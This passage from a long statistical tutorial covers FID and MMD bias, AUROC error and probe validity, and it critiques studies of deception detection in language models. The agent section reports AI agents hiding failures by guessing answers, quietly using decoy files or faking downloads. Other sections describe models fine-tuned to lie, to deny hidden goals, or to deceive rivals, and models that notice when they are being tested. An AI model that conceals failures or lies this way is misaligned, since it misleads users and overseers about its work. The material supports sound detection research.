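$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2(\Sigma_P \Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right).$$

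A lower score means the generated images resemble the real ones more closely. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Both sets come from one source, so the score should be close to zero. With 10,000 images it was about 8.1 and still falling as they added more.

The error depends on what the researcher is measuring, so it can affect rankings. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed two artificial distributions at known distances from a target to stand in for generators. The last column of the table extrapolates from the two sample sizes, assuming the bias halves when the sample doubles.

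| | True distance | 50,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 1123.0 | 1133.7 | 1128.0 | 1122.3 |
| Second distribution | 1114.8 | 1136.2 | 1126.4 | 1116.6 |

The second distribution is closer to the target, but with 50,000 samples it looked farther away in all 100 repetitions. The estimates had standard deviations of 0.5 or less, so error bars would have made the wrong ranking look certain. With 100,000 samples, the ranking was right every time.

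Almost all of this bias comes from the covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million separate entries. For the first distribution, the error in the mean contributes only about 0.01 of the 10.7 points of bias at 50,000 samples.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that real generators have this problem too. They trained two generators with the same architecture, and which one scored better depended on the number of images. The bias is about $K/N$ for $N$ images, where $K$ differs between generators, so giving every generator the same number of images doesn't make the comparison fair.

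Their remedy is extrapolation, which neuroscientists also use for spike counts. They generate 50,000 images, compute the score 15 times on subsets of at least 5,000, and fit a straight line to the scores against $1/N$. As a check, they accurately predict the score for 100,000 images from 50,000. A study with a few hundred hidden states is unlikely to have enough data for this method.

No formula can remove the bias of the FID for every distribution. Bińkowski and colleagues prove this by gradually mixing one distribution into another. The average of any estimate from $n$ samples is then a polynomial in the mixing proportion, but the FID is not, because it contains a square root.

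### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this obstacle. It starts from a kernel, a function $k(x, y)$ that measures how similar two vectors are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) define the squared MMD as

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y),$$

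where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from one distribution and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. It compares the average similarity within the conditions to the average similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the distributions are identical. If the kernel is the ordinary dot product, the MMD is the distance between the means.

The *biased* estimator averages the kernel over all pairs in the samples, including each vector paired with itself. A vector is more similar to itself than to others, so these pairs inflate the similarity within each condition. If the conditions do not differ, the biased estimator averages

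$$\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)\left(\mathbb{E}\,k(x, x) - \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x')\right).$$

If the kernel is the dot product, the second bracket is the trace of the covariance matrix, so the formula again gives 82 for the two samples in 4,096 dimensions.

The *unbiased* estimator leaves out the self-pairs and averages exactly zero if the conditions do not differ, so it is often negative. For the 20 marbles drawn twice from one bag, with a kernel that is 1 for marbles of the same colour and 0 otherwise, the biased estimate is 0.065 and the unbiased one is −0.003. The formula gives an average of 0.067 for the biased estimator.

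A Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, so the bias is at most $\tfrac{1}{n} + \tfrac{1}{m}$ in any number of dimensions. The bias can still matter, because real differences can also produce small values. With the same-or-different kernel, 128 equally likely experts and 500 samples per condition, the bias is 0.004. If each condition instead used its own 64 experts equally often, the true squared MMD would be 0.031. The bias is 13% of that, a little more than the corresponding share for JSD.

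Bińkowski and colleagues used the unbiased estimator in the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which they proposed as a replacement for the FID. On the CIFAR-10 comparison, the KID was essentially zero with 2,000 images, when the FID was still large. Researchers now usually set a test's threshold by shuffling the labels, according to *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025).

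### A trained kernel needs fresh data

A Gaussian kernel weights all directions equally, so it can miss a difference confined to a few of them. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) train a neural network to transform the vectors before the kernel compares them. The training maximises the estimated squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, which for large samples also maximises the chance of detecting a difference.

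Both estimators are unreliable on the data used to train the kernel. Projecting the two earlier samples of 100 vectors onto the line through their averages separates the groups by 9 standard deviations, with no overlap. A classifier using this axis would score perfectly on these 200 vectors but do no better than chance on new ones, because the direction reflects only random variation in the original 200.

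Shuffling the labels doesn't help unless the researcher retrains the kernel for every shuffle. Even then, the test may fail to detect a large real difference. *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016) points out that a classifier flexible enough to fit any labels gets 100% accuracy on its own training data under every shuffle. The original result is then no better than the shuffled ones.

Liu and colleagues therefore split the data, training the kernel on one part and computing the MMD and its permutation threshold on the other. If the split leaves too little training data, the kernel fits chance patterns in it and does poorly on the test part (*Meta Two-Sample Testing*, 2021).

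### Agents that hide their failures

Li and colleagues applied a trained kernel to agents that misreport their work. The tasks follow Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, who gave agents ordinary requests that they could not complete. There are five types:

- the tool for reading a file is broken
- the file doesn't contain the answer
- the file is unreadable, but a similarly named decoy is in the same folder
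- the agent has to download a document and then use it, but has no download tool
- the document to be downloaded does not exist

An honest agent reports the problem. A deceptive one might guess an answer, use the decoy without mentioning it, or write a fake document and present it as the download. Nobody asked the agents to deceive, but across 11 models they failed to report the broken reading tool in 62.5% of cases on average.

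Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write more tasks of the same five types and ran them with Qwen3-14B as the agent. They collected 1,500 trajectories (complete records of an agent's steps) for training and 500 for testing, with each set half honest and half deceptive. In every trajectory they located the decisive step, the first one that reveals the outcome (such as writing a fake file or admitting the failure), and used only the steps before it.

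For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens the agent wrote in a step and then over the steps. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per hidden state, so each trajectory became a list of about 200,000 numbers. With so many dimensions and only 1,500 trajectories, a straight boundary could separate the training set perfectly even if the labels were random, so the results that matter are those on the 500 test trajectories.

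The trained kernel compares a new trajectory with the honest and deceptive training trajectories, and the score is higher if the new trajectory is more like the deceptive ones. The AUROC was 89.4% with all the steps before the decisive one. Li and colleagues then removed the latest steps, training a new detector for each shorter window, and the AUROC was still 90.4% without the last seven.

Li and colleagues also applied the detectors, without retraining, to the beginning of each trajectory. The average AUROC of the eight detectors was 51.2% with only the first step, hardly better than guessing, and rose to 80.0% with the first ten steps. They conclude that signs of deception build up as the agent works and are present well before it deceives anyone.

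### Why the biased estimator does no harm here

Li and colleagues train the kernel with the unbiased estimator but compute the scores with the biased one. The unbiased estimator needs at least two vectors in each set, and a new trajectory provides only one. Switching estimators does not affect the results.

Write $G$ for the new trajectory, and $H$ and $D$ for the honest and deceptive training trajectories. The biased squared MMD between $G$ and the honest set is

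$$k(G, G) - 2\,\overline{k}(G, H) + \overline{k}(H, H),$$

where a bar means the average over all members of the set, or over all pairs. The score is this quantity minus the same quantity for the deceptive set:

$$s(G) = 2\left[\overline{k}(G, D) - \overline{k}(G, H)\right] + \left[\overline{k}(H, H) - \overline{k}(D, D)\right].$$

The self-similarity $k(G, G)$ has cancelled. The second bracket contains the self-pairs of the training trajectories, but it adds the same constant to every new trajectory's score. This leaves the ranking of the scores unchanged, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. Accuracy also depends on a threshold, but Li and colleagues choose it using scores that contain the same constant.

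### How precise is 89.4%?

An AUROC on test data has no upward bias, but it does have sampling error. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for its standard error. For an AUROC of $A$ with $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative examples, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1 - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_0 - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

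$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random positives both rank above one negative, and $Q_2$ the chance that one positive ranks above two negatives. These terms are needed because each example takes part in many comparisons, so the comparisons aren't independent. In percentage points, the formula gives:

| Trajectories of each kind | Standard error at 90% | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|
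| 250 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 13.2 |

For 89.4% with 250 trajectories of each kind, the standard error is 1.5 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 86.5% to 92.3%. If the result with the last seven steps removed came from 500 other trajectories, the difference between the two results would have a standard error of 2.0 points. If both results came from the same trajectories, their errors would be correlated and the difference would be more precise, as *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) explains. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 1.4 points. The one-point gain is smaller than either standard error, so it is no evidence that prediction works better seven steps earlier.

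### Which trajectories are in each window?

These standard errors assume that every window contains all 500 test trajectories, which is unlikely. Removing the last seven steps leaves nothing unless the agent took at least eight steps before the decisive one. Li and colleagues don't report how many trajectories each window contains, but they say the two download tasks produce longer trajectories than the other three types, so the shorter windows probably consist mostly of download tasks. If 50 trajectories of each kind were left, the standard error would be about 3 points.

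The results suggest that the set of trajectories changes between windows. Li and colleagues tested each of their eight detectors on all eight windows, and every detector scored highest on the window without the last seven steps. Even the detector trained on the full window scored 89.9% there, compared with 89.4% on the full window. The detectors' average AUROC was 90.0% without the last seven steps and 82.6% on the full window. If the trajectories were the same, this would mean that the last seven steps make prediction harder, but the other experiment found that prediction improves as steps accumulate. A more likely explanation is that long trajectories are easier to classify.

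The length of a window may also reveal the outcome. After removing seven steps, a trajectory of 8 steps leaves one step to average, and a trajectory of 15 leaves eight. If deceptive agents tend to take more or fewer steps before the decisive one than honest agents do, a detector could score well by using how far into the task the averaged steps extend. Using the same number of steps from the beginning of every trajectory removes this cue. Results from these fixed-length windows also better indicate how a detector would perform in practice, because a monitor watching an agent can't know that the decisive step is seven steps away.

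However, the score of 80.0%, up from 51.2%, comes only from trajectories with at least ten steps before the decisive one. With ten steps, all eight detectors scored between 74.4% and 85.3%, but with eleven, most were close to guessing. Adding an eleventh step changes an average over ten only slightly, so the drop probably comes from losing the trajectories that had exactly ten. If a few trajectories can change the result that much, the 80.0% is not very reliable. The detectors' agreement adds little evidence, since they all scored the same trajectories.

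Li and colleagues could check all of this without running the agent again. They could report the number of honest and deceptive trajectories in each window, recompute each result using only the trajectories long enough to cover every window, and calculate the AUROC of a detector that uses only the number of steps.

### What the test tasks share with the training tasks

Guo and colleagues built their 200 tasks from only two prompt templates, one for single tasks and one for a download followed by a second task. Li and colleagues' new tasks are of the same five types, with different scenarios. The detector is therefore tested on new trajectories from the same kinds of task, and it may rely on task features that happen to correlate with deception.

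One such feature is the type itself. In Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the model in this study, Guo and colleagues measured deception rates from 67.5% for the decoy tasks to 90% for unreported failures with a missing download tool. Ranking trajectories only by their type's deception rate would give an AUROC of about 63%. That is too low to explain 89.4%, and Li and colleagues also penalise the detector during training for using differences between types. But 50% still isn't the right baseline for this data. Computing the AUROC within each type would avoid the problem.

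The required answer format may matter more. When Guo and colleagues removed format requirements, such as choosing one of several options, from the first two task types, the share of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points in the three models they tested. A hidden state could easily reflect that the prompt requires a multiple-choice answer, and a detector could use this to predict deception even if the state contained no sign of deception itself.

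The 51.2% for the first step is evidence against this explanation. By then the agent has read the whole prompt, so a detector that relied mainly on the prompt should already do well. But these detectors were trained on averages over several steps and may miss the same cue in a single step. A new detector trained on the first step alone would be a much better check.

Similar tasks also reduce the effective sample size. If the 500 test tasks fell into 40 groups of similar tasks, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise from 1.5 to about 2.1 points.

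The most informative test would leave one task type out of training and then predict deception on it. The score may well be lower. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The second figure is partly luck, because those probes were chosen after their results were known, but the paper's experiments with synthetic data suggest that much of the gain is real.

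It is also unclear whether the labels correspond to deception, so a high AUROC shows only that the detector agrees with the labels. An agent that overlooks an error message can write the same false report as one that notices the error and conceals it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Li and colleagues accept that their detector predicts behaviour and not intent.

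Li and colleagues tried to show that the difference between honest and deceptive hidden states affects behaviour. When the detector flagged a trajectory, they added the average difference to the agent's activations. Of 216 flagged trajectories that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest. But of 48 that would have been honest, 13 became deceptive, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how large that part is, but they report no such comparison.

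### Does prediction on new data make significance tests unnecessary?

Li and colleagues report no p-values, but one is hardly necessary for their main result. If the conditions did not differ, the AUROC on independent test data would average 50% regardless of the number of hidden-state dimensions or the flexibility of the detector, so no bias correction is needed. With 250 trajectories of each kind, 89.4% is about 15 standard errors above 50%. Even a much smaller effective sample would leave no serious doubt that honest and deceptive trajectories differ.

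But a score on test data is still a statistic with a null distribution. Liu and colleagues show that the distance of a classifier's test accuracy from 50% is exactly the biased MMD for a particular kernel, so prediction is a form of significance test rather than an alternative to one. The null distribution matters for weaker results. With 20 trajectories of each kind, an AUROC of 65% is only 1.6 standard errors above guessing.

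A score near 50% isn't good evidence that the conditions are the same, either. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) explains that a flexible classifier can find more complicated differences but needs more training data, which leaves less for the test. A detector may therefore miss a real difference because it had too little training data or too little test data.

A permutation test would take little compute here, because the researcher keeps the detector fixed and only has to shuffle the labels of the test trajectories and recompute the AUROC. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) recommends retraining the classifier for each shuffle, but describes the expected difference as small. The p-value is valid without retraining if the training and test data are independent, because the detector was trained without the test labels. If similar tasks are grouped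 together, the shuffle has to preserve the grouping.

As with the harmful prompts in Mixtral, a small p-value would not show what causes the difference. The cause could be the answer format or the number of steps.

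## Honest and dishonest fine-tuned models: what a perfect probe score proves

Some probes score much higher than the agent detector's 89.4%. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned five language models to answer questions either correctly or incorrectly. A linear probe separated the two versions' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every model. Such a probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, which amounts to drawing a flat boundary between the conditions. It can score perfectly by memorising its training data, and even if it hasn't, the difference it found may have nothing to do with honesty.

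### Any labels fit when dimensions outnumber examples

Suppose a researcher records a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for each of 200 prompts. The probe then has 4,096 weights to set and only 200 labels to match. Unless some of the hidden states are exact linear combinations of others, some choice of weights will fit any set of labels. The probe will separate honest prompts from deceptive ones without error, but it would also fit labels assigned by coin toss without error.

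Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the $2^N$ ways to label $N$ points a flat boundary can separate. For boundaries through the origin in $d$ dimensions, the number is

$$C(N, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The proof adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the first $N$ points stays separable with at least one of the two labels for the new point. It stays separable with both exactly when a boundary that separates the first $N$ points can pass through the new one, because a slight tilt puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so $C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1)$, and the formula follows.

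If $N$ is no larger than $d$, all $2^N$ labellings are separable. Most probes have an adjustable offset, which acts as one more dimension. With an offset, four points in a plane, no three of them on a line, have $C(4, 3) = 14$ separable labellings out of 16.

The share of random labellings that are separable falls to exactly one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, which means 8,192 vectors for 4,096 dimensions. The drop is abrupt, from nearly all labellings at 7,800 vectors to almost none at 8,600.

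Cover also examined what such a boundary implies for a new point. A new point is ambiguous if one error-free boundary puts it on one side and another puts it on the other. With fewer training points than dimensions, every new point is ambiguous. Even with ten times as many points as dimensions, about one new point in nine is ambiguous if the labels are random. (Real labels are usually easier, because similar prompts tend to have the same label.)

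With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a perfect score on the training data is no evidence of a difference. A score on new data can be evidence, because it averages 0.5 when the labels are random.

Researchers who study grammar in language models faced a related problem. A probe that reads parts of speech from a model's activations might find grammar there, or it might just learn which words are nouns. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) credits Hewitt and Liang (2019) with the standard remedy. In their *control task*, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity means the probe's capacity to memorise doesn't explain its success, but it doesn't show which property of the activations explains it.

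### Five models with two fine-tunings each

Zolfaghari fine-tuned five models: Gemma-2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, Pythia with 1.4 billion, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. One version of each model was trained on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to elicit common misconceptions, and another on plausible but incorrect answers. Both versions were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter.

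The study calls the result "synthetic dishonesty" because nothing in the training requires the model to know the right answer and hide it. A model that had simply learned false facts would count as dishonest too.

At every layer, Zolfaghari averaged the hidden states over all tokens of a text and trained a probe to tell the honest version's averages from the dishonest version's. With at most 800 vectors of each kind, there were fewer vectors in total than dimensions in every model, so the probe could have fitted any labels on its training data. But the reported scores come from five-fold cross-validation, in which the data are split into five parts, or folds, and each part is scored by a probe trained on the other four.

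The AUROC reached 1.000 in four models, within the first three layers, and 0.9997 in Pythia. With 800 vectors of each kind and no real difference, the standard error would be about 0.014, so sampling error can't explain these scores. Zolfaghari then ran a series of controls:

| Control | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 0.495 to 0.500 |
| Probe that sees only the length of the answer | 0.487 to 0.522 |
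| Probe that sees only how varied the vocabulary is | 0.577 to 0.591 |
| Answers matched for length | falls by at most 0.003 |
| Folds grouped by question | falls by at most 0.019 |
| Same models before fine-tuning | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| Two adapters trained on data unrelated to honesty | about 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Reworded questions | 0.52 to 0.59 |

Each question appears with a correct and an incorrect answer. Ordinary folds can put one answer in the training data and the other in the test data, so the probe is tested on questions it was trained on. Grouping the folds by question prevents this by keeping everything from one question together. The change lowered the probe's score by 0.019 in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest drop, and by less than 0.007 in most models.

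Grouping can matter more than this. When Zolfaghari first compared the two adapters trained on unrelated data, the scores were suspiciously close to 1. Some of the vectors were exact or near copies of one another, which can happen with short or formulaic answers. A probe can classify a test vector correctly by matching it to its copy in the training data. Keeping all copies in the same fold removed this leak, but the scores were still about 0.99 to 1.00.

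### The probe may recognise the training run

A perfect score alone doesn't prove that a probe detects honesty. The two control adapters were trained on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still tell them apart almost perfectly from the first layer on. Any two training runs end with slightly different weights, which shift the activations in slightly different ways. Zolfaghari calls this shift a fingerprint.

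In the first layer of Llama, the honesty probe already scored 1.000, even though the averages of the two conditions were only about 0.05 apart and a typical vector had a length of about 31. AUROC measures how consistently a difference appears, so a very small difference can produce a perfect score if it's the same in every example.

Before fine-tuning, both conditions use the same weights, so a probe would score at chance if the texts were also the same. It scored 0.72 to 0.84, so the text contributes as well, presumably because correct and incorrect answers read differently. The rise to 1.000 after fine-tuning could come from training on incorrect answers, from detectable changes that any training would cause, or from both.

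Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint and the honesty signal are largely separate, because the direction that separates the two control adapters is nearly at right angles to the one that separates the honest and dishonest adapters. The average cosine similarity was between 0.016 and 0.048, where 0 means a right angle. But the honesty direction could still contain a fingerprint. The control adapters come from two training runs and the honest and dishonest adapters from two others, so each pair may have its own fingerprint. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to a right angle. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. We would therefore expect a low similarity even if the honesty probe detected only a fingerprint.

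Removing the control direction also made the honesty probe's predictions worse, raising their log-loss (a penalty for confident mistakes) by 4% to 23%, so the two signals overlap somewhat.

The probes' success on other questions doesn't prove that they detect dishonesty either. Zolfaghari applied them to MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where the AUROC was 0.993 or higher in four models and 0.913 in Pythia. If the probes had learned the topics or wording of TruthfulQA, they should have done badly. But the same adapters processed the MMLU questions, so the probes could be detecting changes that the adapters would make to the activations on any text.

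A better test would be to train several new honest and dishonest adapters for a model, fit the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest. A signal common to all training on incorrect answers would carry over to the other adapters, but a fingerprint of one training run would not. Part of this might need no new training, because the study includes three runs of Gemma-2-2B with different random seeds, and a probe fitted on one run could be tested on the other two.

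The exchangeable unit in this comparison is the fine-tuned model, and each condition has only one. Thousands more questions would make the AUROC more precise for these two adapters, but would not show whether other honest and dishonest adapters differ in the same way.

### Why did the score collapse on reworded questions?

The drop to 0.52–0.59 came from 106 held-out questions that Zolfaghari reworded in three ways: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating into another language and back. Even with 106 examples of each kind, the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.04, so most of these scores are hard to tell from guessing. All 21 scores are above 0.5, but they share the same questions, so they aren't 21 separate pieces of evidence.

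Zolfaghari concludes that the probe depends on the surface wording of the questions. This is hard to reconcile with the MMLU result, since exam questions on physics and world history differ from TruthfulQA much more than reworded questions do. The limitations section suggests another explanation, because the original computing environment was lost and the adapters in the rewording experiment may have been trained with different settings. If the probe was trained on the old adapters and tested on new ones, a score near chance is what we would expect from a probe that had learned the old adapters' fingerprint.

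The missing comparison is the probe's score on the same 106 questions in their original wording, with the same adapters. A score near 1 would mean that the change in wording explains the result, while a score near 0.5 would mean that the probe recognises only the adapters it was trained on.

Zolfaghari also added the honesty direction to the models' activations while they wrote, to test whether this changed how often they answered incorrectly. The effects were small and inconsistent, and many of the inspected answers had degenerated into repetition, so Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about cause.

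### What shuffling the labels can't reveal

A permutation test would not reveal any of this. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection to everything in the activations, including the fingerprint, the wording and any trace of dishonesty. If the real score is far above the shuffled ones, at least one of these differs between the conditions. Zolfaghari's shuffled scores of about 0.5 show that the probing procedure does not produce high scores from random labels, but they can't show which difference the probe uses.

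In the game with allies and rivals, the true bit and the required answer always agree on ally trials, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. A probe trained to predict the truth on these trials is therefore identical to one trained to predict the required answer, and a permutation test on ally trials would give both the same p-value.

On rival trials, the labels for the truth and for the required answer are opposites. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1 - A$, so a single probe's scores for the two must add up to 1. Jayabahu's probe scored 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the required answer, so the two scores contain the same information.

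Aliasing doesn't determine which label the probe will follow. Two of the reward-trained models never learned to lie properly and gave rivals the same answer whatever the true bit was. Their probes were also trained only on ally trials, where the labels agreed just as perfectly, but scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials.

Two probes can both classify one kind of trial perfectly and still disagree on another kind. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of a system prompt telling it to deceive rivals. A single probe, trained on one reference prompt and then left unchanged, scored at least 0.875 on rival trials for every variant. New probes, each trained on one variant's ally trials, scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on that variant's rival trials. On their own, the low scores suggest that some prompts reverse how the model represents the truth, but the fixed probe's scores show no such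 reversal. On the variant where the two differed most, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

In Zolfaghari's data, the first adapter produced all of the honest examples and none of the others, so honesty and adapter identity are perfectly confounded. More examples of the same kind can't separate them. That requires data in which the two labels don't always match, such as data from several adapters per condition.

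### A control that averages 0.5 whatever the data

Another common control replaces the probe's direction with random ones. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used it to check whether six open models distinguish tests from real use. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest a real user or an evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. They then used this direction to rank 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. In every model the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. (Choosing the best layer inflates the score, as a later case explains.)

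The AUROC for random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer. Heidari and colleagues take this to confirm that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness and isn't a general property of the activations.

But the average AUROC over random directions is 0.5 for any data, because a random direction $v$ is exactly as likely as its opposite $-v$. Reversing the direction reverses the ranking, so if $v$ has an AUROC of $A$, then $-v$ has an AUROC of $1 - A$, and the two average 0.5. This would be true even if the MASK and WildChat prompts formed two widely separated clusters.

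Only the spread of the random scores is informative, and it depends on how the activations vary. Suppose hidden states vary equally in 4,096 directions and the two sets of prompts are 10 standard deviations apart. The best direction separates them perfectly, but along a random direction they typically differ by only $10/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.16$ standard deviations. Random scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the hidden states instead vary in only 10 directions and the sets are 3 standard deviations apart, the random scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2. More than 40% of random directions would then score at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.

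Heidari and colleagues report a narrow band around 0.5, which is some evidence that a score of 0.7 is unusual for a random direction. It's unclear how strong this evidence is, because their formula for the random seeds allows for several directions per repeat. If they averaged the scores within each repeat before computing the band, the band is narrower than the spread of scores for single directions. It would be better to draw a thousand random directions and count how many score at least as far from 0.5 as the real one.

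Even a clear result would not show that the direction concerns evaluation, because the MASK and WildChat prompts also differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They consider these features unlikely to dominate the direction, because the prompts within each of the 16 pairs match in all three. Matching helps, but a direction built from matched pairs can still respond to the topic or length of other prompts. The researchers could test for this by building directions from matched pairs that differ in something else, such as formality, and measuring how well those directions separate the MASK and WildChat prompts.

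For Nemotron3-49B, they also averaged the scores over all tokens of each prompt. In the middle layers, test questions from two other benchmarks then fell on one side of the WildChat prompts and those from MASK on the other, giving an AUROC of about 0.3. A direction that represented being tested should put all three benchmarks on the same side.

Random directions are a much better control for quantities that can't be negative. Heidari and colleagues also measured the mutual information between a prompt's position along the direction and how openly the model then remarked on being tested. The highest value over all layers was below 0.04 nats. Opposite directions give the same mutual information, so values from random directions don't cancel, and they show how much arises by chance. In all six models, the peak for the real direction was within about 0.006 nats of the peak for random directions,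 so there is no sign of a relationship.

### Should the probe be refitted for every shuffle?

A researcher who repeated a study would get new test examples and a slightly different probe, because the training examples would also be new. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, draws examples from the existing data at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. If the probe stays fixed, this estimate omits the variation from training it.

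Braun compared this bootstrap with a permutation test that refits the probe for every shuffle. The aim was to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training, by testing whether a probe can separate them from similar questions the model hasn't seen. In simulations without memorisation, with tests at the 5% level, the bootstrap's false-positive rate was between 3.0% and 8.7%, depending on the setting, and the permutation test's was between 2.0% and 2.5%. Each setting had only 40 to 60 simulated data sets, so each rate could easily be off by three percentage points, but one would expect the bootstrap's rate to be higher.

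A fixed probe is fine when the test data are independent of the training data, as they were for the agent detector. Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing, so the labels affect the probe as well as its score.

Refitting sounds expensive, but Braun uses a probe for which it costs almost nothing. In ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, the predictions for all examples are

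$$\hat u = \Pi y,$$

where $y$ is the list of labels and the matrix $\Pi$ depends only on the activations and the division into folds. The researcher computes $\Pi$ once and then multiplies it by each shuffled list of labels. With 1,000 examples per condition, 2,000 shuffles take 2.4 seconds per layer, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours if every probe is fitted from scratch.

Braun also found that subtracting a control can introduce a small-sample error. To allow for differences in wording, one can train a second probe on surface features of the text and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. In simulations where the wording differed but the model had memorised nothing, this method falsely detected memorisation 3% of the time with 96 surface features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. With more features, the second probe had more weights to estimate from the same examples, so its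 accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, leaving a gap between the probes that looked like memorisation.

Braun's final method avoids this by testing how accuracy changes from layer to layer, after subtracting the corresponding profile for two halves of the unseen questions. On real models, however, this correction varied with how the questions were split, and its standard deviation across splits was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the statistic under shuffled labels. Accounting for this variation raised the study's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

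### Resampling questions instead of answers

The bootstrap also has to draw the right unit. In Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), *Telling FIBS*, the researchers tested probes on eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about its own goal, which it falsely denied, and about goals it didn't have, which it truthfully denied. One set of weights produced both the lies and the honest answers, so an adapter's fingerprint can't separate them. (The questions do differ, so a probe could still react to the subject.)

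The models answered each question up to eight times. To get confidence intervals, Hollinsworth and colleagues drew whole questions at random and kept all the answers to each. One model, trained to hide that it knows the user is female, gave 621 lies and 475 honest answers. The AUROC was 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.87. The Hanley–McNeil formula, which assumes that all the answers are independent, gives an interval from about 0.78 to 0.83. The interval from drawing whole questions is 2.8 times as wide, so the answers carry about an eighth as much information as the same number of independent answers would. Because each question had at most eight answers, the repeated answers added almost nothing.

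Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a second experiment on politically sensitive questions that some Chinese models answer falsely, and computed its intervals by resampling individual answers. They note that these intervals understate the variation between questions, because each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions. With only two questions, resampling whole questions wouldn't help much either, because the bootstrap could only draw the first question twice, the second twice, or one of each.

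## The dead salmon: testing thousands of units at once

Researchers who compare two conditions usually run many tests. They can test every layer, expert and sparse-autoencoder latent, and with thousands of tests, some will look significant by chance. Neuroscientists face the same problem in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which divides the brain into tens of thousands of small boxes called voxels and tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in each one.

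*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated the problem by scanning a dead fish. The researchers showed it photographs of people in social situations, alternating 10 seconds of photographs with 12 seconds of rest, and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested every voxel for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels.

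Of the 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. A threshold of 0.001 would let through about 8 voxels by chance, before applying the rule about groups. Sixteen is still unsurprising, because the standard preprocessing blurs neighbouring voxels together, which makes false positives cluster. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even when they allowed an error rate of 25% instead of the usual 5%.

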